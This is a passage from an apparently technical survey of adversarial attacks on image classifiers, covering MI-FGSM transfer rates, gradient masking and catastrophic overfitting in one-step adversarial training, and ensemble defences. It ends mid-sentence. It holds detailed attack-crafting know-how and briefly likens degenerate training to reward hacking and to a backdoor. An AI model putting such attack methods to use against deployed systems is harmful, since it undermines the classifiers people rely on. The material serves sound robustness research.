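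### Transfer between ImageNet classifiers

Dong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all their models classified correctly. They computed adversarial examples on one network at a time, with ε = 16/255, ten steps for the iterative attacks and μ = 1, and then measured how often each network misclassified them. These are the success rates for images computed on Inception v3:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
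|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

I-FGSM is much stronger than FGSM on the source network but weaker on the other three. MI-FGSM matches I-FGSM on the source and at least doubles its success rate on the other three. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with each of the four networks as the source, for twelve source-target pairs. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all twelve, at 1.8 to 3 times that of I-FGSM. I-FGSM did worse than FGSM in ten pairs and slightly better in two, both with Inception v3 as the target. All these targets had ordinary training, and the same attacks succeeded far less often against adversarially trained networks.

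The exact rates depend on the sample of images and other details. For the transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 with ten steps and ε = 16, Wang, Lin and colleagues measured a success rate of 44.5% for MI-FGSM in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021), while Yin, Zhang and colleagues measured 54.3% in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020). Yin and colleagues also tested PGD, which Dong and colleagues had not. PGD transferred poorly in this setting. It fooled the source model on 99.8% of the images but Inception v4 on only 18.9%, a lower rate than I-FGSM (27.5%) or FGSM (32.1%).

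Dong and colleagues looked for a good decay factor by attacking Inception v3 with values of μ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1. Success on the other networks rose until about μ = 1, then fell. They also varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 10. With one step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both the same as FGSM. As the number of steps grew, I-FGSM's transfer success gradually fell while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

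Later tests with more steps qualify this result. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, computed adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% with 2 steps to 15.5% with 20. MI-FGSM's success rate also fell with more steps, although momentum made it more stable. Adding steps to strengthen a white-box attack may therefore make its images less effective against other models.

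Dong and colleagues tested budgets (ε) from 1 to 40, using attack steps of one brightness level, so the number of steps grew with ε. The transfer success of all the attacks rose roughly in a straight line with ε, and MI-FGSM's rose fastest. An attacker who needs a given success rate can therefore use a smaller change with MI-FGSM.

The ℓ2 results show the same pattern. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the one-step attack succeeded on 41.0% of images, the plain iterative attack on 39.9% and the momentum attack on 67.6%. These rates are higher than in the ℓ∞ test partly because the ℓ2 budget allows a larger set of perturbations. Dong and colleagues set the budget to 16√N for an image with N pixel values. This is the ℓ2 length of a change that moves every value by 16, so the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ box.

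Targeted attacks transfer much less well, because they succeed only if the other network gives one particular wrong label. Even with ε = 48 and images computed on six networks together, MI-FGSM succeeded on only 11% to 18% of images when the remaining network had ordinary training. I-FGSM succeeded on 3% to 9%, and FGSM almost never did.

### Why momentum might help transfer

In Dong and colleagues' explanation, networks trained for the same task learn similar but not identical boundaries between labels. Near a given image, each network has some regions where it makes a mistake that the others don't. I-FGSM follows the source's gradient closely at every step, so it easily ends in such a region. In their terms, it "overfits" the source, whereas FGSM "underfits" it by treating the loss as linear. Momentum steadies the direction of the search, which makes it less likely to get trapped in a region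 peculiar to the source.

Creating an adversarial example is analogous to training a network. The example's pixels correspond to the weights, the source model to the training data, and the target model to the test data. An attack that succeeds on the source but not on the target therefore resembles a network that has memorised its training images.

There is good evidence that an attack can be strong on the source model and still transfer poorly to other models. I-FGSM transfers less well as it takes more steps, even though its success on the source stays near 100%. AutoAttack, the standard test of white-box robustness, is an even clearer example. In Tao and colleagues' experiments it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images, but only 13.9% of those images fooled Inception v3, compared with 18.5% for I-FGSM and 36.3% for MI-FGSM.

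Dong and colleagues tested whether momentum steadies the search by measuring the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over 1,000 images. The similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. This follows almost directly from the algorithm, because with μ = 1 each running sum is the previous sum plus one normalised gradient, so the two usually point in similar directions.

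The claim that steadiness improves transfer is the weakest part of the argument, because Dong and colleagues did not check whether the two attacks ended in different kinds of regions. Steadiness also cannot be enough by itself, since FGSM never changes direction yet transfers less well than MI-FGSM. Raising μ from 1 to 2 gives the early gradients even more influence but makes the attack succeed less often. The attack apparently needs new gradients at each step as well as some influence from earlier ones.

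Dong and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that a steadier direction gives the total change a larger ℓ2 norm and larger changes may transfer better. This is plausible because, with the step size used, a pixel reaches the edge of the box only if it never reverses. I-FGSM therefore leaves many pixels short of the limit, and MI-FGSM leaves fewer. This would also explain why I-FGSM usually transfers worse than FGSM, which moves almost every pixel by the full ε. But if the ℓ2 norm were all that mattered, FGSM would transfer best of the three, and it doesn't.

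Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, though their aim was to make attacks less visible. They added a penalty to MI-FGSM that discourages pixels from reaching the limit, and called the result STMI. They generated the attacks on ResNet-50 and averaged the success rates over that network and seven others at ε = 16/255. They also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared change per pixel falls, so a higher PSNR means a smaller ℓ2 norm.

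| Attack | Average success | PSNR | Approximate root-mean-square change, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 | 9.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.9 | 11.5 |
| STMI | 44.2% | 29.5 | 8.6 |

The first two rows fit the ℓ2 explanation, since MI-FGSM makes larger changes than PGD and transfers better. STMI doesn't fit it, because its changes are smaller than PGD's but it succeeds as often as MI-FGSM. The averages include the source network, which all three attacks probably fool almost every time. If so, the success rate on the seven other networks is about 22% for PGD, 35% for MI-FGSM and 36% for STMI.

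Dai and colleagues also tried penalties on the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of the change. Both made the ℓ2 norm smaller than MI-FGSM's, and neither changed the average success rate by more than two percentage points. A large ℓ2 norm is therefore not necessary for the extra transfer. It may still contribute, because the penalties also affect which pixels change, and they tuned the penalty strength separately for each attack.

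At the same ε, PGD's images look cleaner than MI-FGSM's, but PGD also fools fewer models, so the comparison isn't quite fair. When Dai and colleagues lowered ε for the stronger transfer attacks until their success rate matched PGD's 32%, the changes those attacks made were less visible than PGD's.

Momentum may also help attacks transfer by reducing interactions between pixel changes. Two pixel changes interact if their joint effect on the loss differs from the sum of their separate effects. A change to the image that depends on many such interactions may exploit details of the source network that another network lacks. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) proves that momentum reduces these interactions in most cases, compared with a plain multi-step attack. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*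 (2022) extends the argument to eleven other ways of improving transfer. The later proofs leave out the clipping and sign operations, which is a serious gap for MI-FGSM because the sign operation determines how far each pixel moves and discards the relative sizes in the running sum.

### Later variants

Several researchers have kept the running sum but changed where the attacker computes the gradients added to it. In the Nesterov variant, NI-FGSM, the attacker first moves the image a little way along the old sum and computes the gradient there, to see how the slope changes ahead before choosing the actual step. Wang and colleagues (2021) tried looking ahead along the previous gradient alone, then developed an enhanced version, EMI-FGSM, which averages the gradients at 11 points on a line through the current image at each step and adds this average to the sum.

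In tests using images crafted on Inception v3 to attack Inception v4, the success rate was 44.5% for MI-FGSM, 51.9% for NI-FGSM, 60.2% for looking ahead along the previous gradient and 72.7% for EMI-FGSM. All four attacks took ten steps, but EMI-FGSM computed 110 gradients per image while the others computed ten. It is therefore unclear how large its advantage would be if every attack computed the same number of gradients, especially since giving MI-FGSM more steps tends not to help.

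Another group of variants borrows better optimisers from network training. Yin and colleagues adapted Adam, a widely used training method that adjusts the step for each weight based on the size of its past gradients. Their attack raised the success rate from 54.3% to 60.7% on the same pair of networks. But a better optimiser for training does not always give a better attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison, found that a related attack based on Adam did slightly worse than MI-FGSM.

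Recent theoretical work has concentrated on the sign step. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* points to simple convex problems on which methods that follow the sign of the gradient never settle at the best point. This can happen because each step is the same size however close the peak is, as in the I-FGSM run that alternated between v = 2 and v = 4. Tao and colleagues describe the problem by rewriting the sign as the gradient divided by its absolute value. Each pixel then has an effective step size of α divided by the absolute value of its gradient, so the effective step size grows as the gradient shrinks near a peak. In MI-FGSM, the running sum replaces the gradient in this formula, which makes the effective step size steadier but does not make it shrink.

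Their remedy replaces the sign with a per-pixel multiplier that can fall during the run but never rise. They prove that the loss at the average of the visited images then approaches the maximum at a rate of 1/√T if the loss is concave, meaning it has no dips between peaks. Mądry and colleagues found separate maxima in their experiments, so the loss of a deep network is not concave over the whole box. The change still raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 36.3% to 41.3% on the transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception v3.

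This gain may come from larger changes to the image rather than better convergence. Tao and colleagues also used a base step two to four times as large as ε/T, which lets more pixels reach the edge of the box. When Dai and colleagues tested the modified attack, its changes had a larger ℓ2 norm than MI-FGSM's, and its PSNR was 25.6, compared with 26.9 for MI-FGSM. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the decaying steps from that of the larger changes.

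Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark covers more than a hundred transfer attacks and shows how much the field has changed since 2017. The main tests use 1,000 ImageNet-style images, ResNet-50 as the source model, ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The averages below cover the seven normally trained networks other than the source and exclude the defended models.

| Attack | Main idea | Average transfer success |
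|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | current gradient only | 19.6% |
| FGSM | one step | 28.5% |
| MI-FGSM | running sum of gradients | 34.3% |
| NI-FGSM | gradient at a point further ahead | 37.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | correction from gradients at nearby images | 54.6% |
| EMI-FGSM | average gradient along a line | 58.3% |
| MEF | search for broad, flat areas of high loss | 86.7% |
| OPS | random transformations and perturbations of the image | 96.5% |

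MI-FGSM's average combines widely different success rates across target models. The attack fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network like the source model, on 57.9% of images, but fooled a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on only 14.5%. The OPS attack fooled the same transformer on 90.6%.

The most successful attacks in the table use gradients from many nearby or altered versions of the image. MEF searches for images whose whole neighbourhood has high loss. The target model's loss surface differs somewhat from the source model's, so a broad area of high loss is more likely than a narrow peak to exist on both. This explanation fits Dong and colleagues' idea that poor transfer comes from regions peculiar to the source model, but it treats the width of the region as more important than the steadiness of the path towards it.

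MI-FGSM is no longer a leading transfer attack when used alone. A model that withstands MI-FGSM images generated on ResNet-50 may still misclassify OPS images generated on the same network with the same ε. MI-FGSM is still widely used as a baseline and as a component of other attacks. Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses it as the search method for attacks that transform the image, replace the loss, modify the source network or combine several source networks, unless the attack has its own.

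## Models trained against a one-step attack

PGD and MI-FGSM compute a new gradient at every step, while FGSM computes only one, at the original image. A network can therefore resist FGSM without becoming harder to fool with other attacks, as long as the gradient of its loss at the original image sends FGSM in a harmless direction. Training on FGSM images often produces such a network, with little or no resistance to PGD.

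### Two solutions with the same training loss

In one-step adversarial training, the FGSM image takes the place of the worst image in the box. The goal becomes

min_θ E_(x,y) [ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ], where x_FGSM = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The weights θ appear twice. They determine the loss on the attacked image, and they also determine the gradient, and therefore which image the attack produces. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a sufficiently flexible network can then minimise the training loss in two very different ways. In the robust solution, no image in the box has a high loss:

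L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.

In the degenerate solution, high-loss images still exist, but FGSM doesn't find them:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y).

Training measures only the left-hand side, which can be equally low in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

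A one-pixel loss shows how this can happen. The attacker may again change the pixel by an amount v between −8 and 8, and the loss follows straight lines between these points:

| v | −8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A kink one brightness step wide makes the slope at v = 0 positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to v = 8, where the loss is 0.1. The maximum loss is 6.1, in the opposite direction at v = −8. Because training uses the loss of 0.1, it barely corrects the model on this image, even though the image is highly vulnerable.

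I-FGSM with steps of 2 fails here as well. It moves to v = 2, where the slope is slightly negative, then moves back to 0 and repeats the cycle. PGD does better because it starts at a random point. Nearly half of the possible starting points lie below −0.5, and from there every step moves towards −8.

### Why a linear classifier has only the robust solution

The degenerate solution requires a loss whose slope changes direction inside the box. In a linear classifier with two labels, the sign of each pixel's gradient is the same everywhere. The three-pixel classifier from the first section had the gradient (2, −1, 3), and with ε = 0.1 FGSM moved the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the corner of the box at (0.6, 0.4, 0.6). If PGD starts at the random point (0.43, 0.58, 0.52) and takes steps of 0.05, it passes through (0.48, 0.53, 0.57), (0.53, 0.48, 0.6) and (0.58, 0.43, 0.6), then reaches the same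 corner on its fourth step. MI-FGSM ends there too, because all the gradients in its running sum have the same signs.

Since FGSM finds the worst image in the box for such a classifier, low loss on FGSM images means low loss on every image in the box, and the model cannot specialise to FGSM as opposed to ℓ∞ PGD. (With three or more labels, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can change direction within the box, so the match is no longer exact.)

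Mądry and colleagues note that when the budget is small, a deep network's loss is often linear enough within the box for FGSM to find images similar to those that PGD finds, which makes FGSM a reasonable training attack. At larger budgets, the two attacks find different images.

### Masked gradients in an ImageNet network

Tramèr and colleagues found the degenerate solution in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The training attack was a close relative of FGSM that took one sign step towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, with a budget of up to 16/256.

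Tramèr and colleagues measured how well this attack solves the inner maximisation by comparing its loss with the loss that an iterative attack reached on the same images. Averaged over 1,000 images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. They write that the attack "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", which could also mean that it falls just 19% short, but then 7% would be the better result, and they treat it as the worse one. The real percentages could be even lower, because the iterative attack may not reach the true maximum.

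The direction of the step also became less useful. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, which makes them almost perpendicular. The loss did not flatten near the images, since the average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17. This was gradient masking because the gradients, though larger, did not point toward the harmful changes. The similarity was already low for the ordinary network, so a single step of this size was a crude approximation of the multi-step attack even before adversarial training made it worse.

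The error rates reveal the masking without any need to inspect the loss surface. These are the shares of 10,000 test images that each network mislabelled under the one-step attack at ε = 16/256, with the error on unchanged images for comparison:

| Network that supplied the gradients | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged images) | 22.0% | 22.0% |
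| The target itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |

An attacker normally causes the most errors by using the target's own gradients, and this was true for the ordinary network. But the adversarially trained network made more errors on adversarial images made using other models than on those made using the network itself. This reversal is a warning sign of gradient masking, because a white-box attacker could have made the same changes to the images but failed to find them.

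The adversarially trained network also produced weaker attacks on other models. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the attack images computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained version. Training had apparently made the attack itself worse, since images from a network that had only learned to withstand its own attack images should have fooled Inception v4 just as often as before.

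For each of 500 images, Tramèr and colleagues also looked for up to 100 perturbations that were at right angles to one another, closely aligned with the gradient and able to cause an error. At budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images when attacking the adversarially trained network, so the gradient was no help to an attacker there. For most of the other images they found at least 90, which means the network was still very vulnerable on those.

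### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading slope exists only close to the original image, an attacker can avoid it by measuring the gradient somewhere else. Tramèr and colleagues' attack first moves every pixel up or down by α at random and then takes one gradient step with the rest of the budget:

x′ = x + α · sign(r)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y)).

Here r holds one random number per pixel, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The total change never exceeds ε, and like FGSM, the attack needs only one gradient. In the one-pixel example with α = 4, half of the runs start at v = −4 and follow the slope to −8, where the loss is 6.1. The other half start at v = 4 and return to 0, where the loss is 0.2.

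Tramèr and colleagues tested the least-likely-label version of this attack on ImageNet with α = ε/2. They compared it with the plain one-step attack and with an iterative attack of two steps:

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
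| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also worked better than the two-step attack, whose first step follows the gradient at the original image. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion holds for this network but not for the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, on which two gradient steps worked slightly better than a random step followed by a gradient step.

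Training on the randomised attack does not necessarily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on it for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The network classified more than 90% of images correctly under that attack, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, creates some of the training images by attacking other networks, whose gradients do not change as the new network trains.

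### Label leaking

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with ε = 8, and measured its accuracy on unchanged, FGSM and PGD images:

| Training | Unchanged | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM training left the network with no measurable resistance to PGD. A smaller network gave the same result, with 90.9% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

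Both FGSM-trained networks were also more accurate on attacked images than on unchanged ones. The box of allowed images includes the unchanged image, so the worst image in the box can never be easier to classify. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the attack failed to find the harmful changes, not that the networks were robust.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to label leaking, a term from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and its single step produces a very restricted set of patterns. A network can learn to recognise those patterns and infer the label from them, so the attack raises accuracy instead of lowering it.

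Label leaking and gradient masking can occur separately. The attack on Inception v3 used the least likely label instead of the correct one, and the adversarially trained network made slightly more errors under that attack (26.6%) than on unchanged images (22.0%). The network showed no sign of label leaking, but its gradients were badly misleading.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with FGSM may be robust to PGD for many epochs and then lose nearly all of that robustness at once. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter identified this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in 2020 in work on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

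Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse batch by batch in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still withstood FGSM. Across three runs, the collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21.

Pan saved a copy of the network every 100 batches. Between two successive copies, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, which makes sense because once FGSM makes only harmless changes, the network is in effect training on clean images.

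The FGSM direction starts to become unreliable before robustness disappears. In finer recordings, the cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. An epoch in this set-up has about 383 batches, so checking once per epoch can easily miss the warning. A weak iterative attack may not reveal even the collapse. Under three PGD steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 6/255, measured accuracy rose to 86% as the network became defenceless against ten steps.

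About 16% of the previously robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images for which the correct label's logit was only slightly above the next-highest logit while the network was still robust.

To find out why further training doesn't repair the damage, Pan compared the current weights with a running average of past weights, which remained robust during the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than about 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Reducing the training loss therefore gave almost no push back toward the robust weights. This is good evidence for Tramèr and colleagues' view that there are two solutions with nearly the same training loss, although it comes from one architecture and one dataset.

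*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another early sign. Before the collapse, a few "abnormal" examples appear, meaning attacked training images with a lower loss than the originals. In the one-pixel example, FGSM produces one by lowering the loss from 0.2 to 0.1.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the collapse differently, comparing it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond in a fixed way to a trigger pattern. The comparison fits label leaking well, since the FGSM pattern could act as the trigger. It is also compatible with Pan's account of how the weights reach the collapsed state and why they stay there.

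### Preventing the collapse

PGD training is the safer choice, but it takes much longer. Researchers have therefore tried to make one-step training reliable, mostly by changing where the attack starts or by penalising signs of a misleading gradient:

- FGSM-RS, from Wong and colleagues, adds uniform random noise to the image before the gradient step.
- GradAlign, which Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion introduced in 2020, adds a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points have different directions. The one-pixel loss would incur this penalty, since its slopes at v = 0 and v = −4 have opposite signs.
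- N-FGSM, from 2022, uses stronger noise than FGSM-RS and, as *SORA* (2026) notes, leaves out the clipping step. Its training images can therefore lie outside the ε-box.
- AAER penalises the abnormal examples whose loss falls under attack.
- LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same networks, data and training schedule. They ran each one three times. The CIFAR-10 results below are for ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs after the AutoAttack score:

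| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM-RS | 48.3% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.2% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 minutes |

The last row is the fairest comparison for the one-step methods, which also average the weights over training. LIET's accuracy under AutoAttack is within about half a percentage point of that row's, and LIET takes less than 40% of the time. N-FGSM gets nearly the same accuracy as GradAlign in a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with larger images, GradAlign takes even longer than PGD training.

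Plain FGSM may have collapsed in training despite its figure, because Pan and Yao test the version of each network that scored best under PGD on a separate set of validation images. If a run collapses, that version comes from before the collapse. This is a sensible way to train a usable model, but it hides how often a method fails. The large spread for FGSM-RS suggests that a random start alone is unreliable, much as Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiment did.

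Some one-step methods score much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, so even 50 PGD steps can miss a failure that AutoAttack detects. SSAT scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 47.2% under PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and a third at about 3% would produce that mean and deviation.

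A defence that works well on one dataset may work poorly on another. NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, slightly more than LIET. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 14.4%, compared with LIET's 26.6%.

Pan's 2026 remedy relies on the robustness of the averaged weights. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under ten PGD steps on validation images. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 percentage points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with their running average. Pan added this reset to a one-step method that resembles NuAT and had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without it. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD training with weight averaging.

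Final accuracy depends heavily on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6%. A threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, after the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and gave 7.9%. The reset cannot save plain FGSM training, because its averaged weights eventually drift too. Pan also acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One-step training can now nearly match PGD training on standard benchmarks, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably.

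### Deepfake detectors trained on prepared images

A model can also specialise to a search method when the attack does not depend on the model's own weights. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) studied five detectors of manipulated faces. They trained the detectors first on clean images, then again from scratch on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% attacked images.

The attacks were FGSM, PGD with four steps from a random start, and FPBA, which also exploits the image's frequency content. All used an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255. Averaged over the five detectors, the attack success rates were:

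| Attacked images in training | FGSM test | PGD test | FPBA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 0.4% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| PGD | 31.1% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| FPBA | 32.1% | 52.3% | 1.4% |

Every detector became almost immune to the attack used in its training and remained vulnerable to the others, though far less than without adversarial training. This remaining vulnerability varied widely. PGD fooled one FGSM-trained detector on 7.9% of images and another on 72.0%. FGSM's success rate against the PGD-trained detectors ranged from 7.0% to 42.7%.

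Serrano and colleagues appear to have made the attacked training images once, before training. They don't say so outright, but they describe building fixed training sets that pair each attacked image with its original. Standard adversarial training instead computes new attacks for every batch.

The test images, like the training images, came from the undefended detectors. "White box" in this study means that the attacker used the same architecture and dataset, not the gradients of the detector under test. Changes to a retrained detector's loss therefore could not weaken the training attack or the test attack, so gradient masking cannot explain the results.

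More likely, the detectors learned to recognise the patterns that PGD added to their training images. On clean test images, the PGD-trained detectors had an average AUC of 95.5%. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, so they made some mistakes on clean images, but they made almost none on PGD images. As in label leaking, the added pattern may have become a clue to the correct answer, and a different attack would not add the same clue.

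These results show specialisation to a stock of prepared images and are weak evidence about training on fresh PGD images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on fresh PGD images was more accurate under FGSM (56.1%) than under PGD (45.8%), the reverse of the pattern in the detectors. Serrano and colleagues also report seeing no catastrophic overfitting, but they judged this by performance on clean images, and in Pan's experiment accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse.

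Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, found that protection transferred much better between attacks in models that assess loan applications. Training against one gradient-based attack also protected well against others. They tested logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. For logistic regression, FGSM and PGD find the same worst change within a given ℓ∞ box, so training against one also protects against the other.

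## Ensemble adversarial training and MI-FGSM attacks from other models

Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to stop a network from weakening its own training attack. They computed some of the attacked images on other, already trained networks with fixed weights, so changes to the weights of the network being trained cannot make those images weaker.

### Training on images from fixed networks

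For each batch, the training program picks a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks. It then replaces half of the batch with one-step attack images computed on that source. Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks in this way:

| Short name | Network in training | Fixed networks |
|---|---|---|
| v3-ens3 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet-50 |
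| v3-ens4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet-50, Inception-ResNet v2 |
| IncRes-ens | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 |

The program can compute the fixed networks' gradients once, before training starts, so each batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary one-step adversarial training. But the ensemble-trained Inception v3 models took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for the model trained with the one-step method.

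Tramèr and colleagues tested the networks on adversarial images made with three other networks that were not used in training. They made the images with five attacks: FGSM, its least-likely-label version, that version with a random first step, I-FGSM and PGD. The last column below gives the highest error rate that any of these transferred attacks caused at ε = 16/256.

| Network | Unchanged images | One-step attack on its own gradients | Worst transferred attack |
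|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| v3-ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| v3-ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| IncRes-ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For IncRes-ens, the worst transferred attack added only about seven percentage points to the error on unchanged images. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped v3-ens4 against transferred images. It also made v3-ens4 much weaker against its own one-step attack, which supplied only a quarter of the attacked images in training instead of a third. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the network being trained, and only slightly from the variety of sources.

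The new networks also had less gradient masking. The one-step attack reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss on v3-ens3 and 18% on v3-ens4, up from 7% after one-step training. In the white-box setting, however, iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step caused about as many errors as they did on the one-step network. The training therefore protected the networks against adversarial images made with other networks' gradients, but not against images made with their own.

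### What the theorem promises

Tramèr and colleagues support the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that meet different data in use than in training. Informally, if a network resists the fixed attacks used in training, its error under a future transfer attack is bounded, provided that the future attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the training attacks. In the formal version, with high probability,

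loss under the future attack ≤ loss on the training attacks + D + terms that shrink as the training set grows.

D measures how different the future attack is from the training attacks. Two networks of the kind being trained agree on the labels of some fraction of the images from a training attack, and some fraction of the images from the future attack. The distance for that training attack is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of networks, and D is the average distance over all the training attacks. D is small if the attacks rank networks similarly, so that a network that resists the training attacks better than another also resists the future attack better.

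The bound on the error rate is useful only if D is small. D is the largest difference, over pairs of networks, between how often the two disagree on images from the training attacks and how often they disagree on images from the future attack. Very flexible networks might include a pair that agree on every image from the training attacks and disagree on every image from the future one. D would then be 1, its largest possible value, and the bound would not limit the error rate. Tramèr and colleagues describe stronger guarantees for ImageNet as apparently out of reach and rely on experiments instead.

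None of the attacks in those experiments was a strong transfer attack by later standards. FGSM was the strongest of the five attacks because the iterative ones transferred poorly. Attacking all three outside networks together did no better than attacking them one at a time. Dong and colleagues attacked the same three networks with MI-FGSM, which transfers better than FGSM or I-FGSM, and computed the adversarial images on several source networks at once.

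### Fusing the logits of several networks

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. To attack K networks together, Dong and colleagues take a weighted average of their logits,

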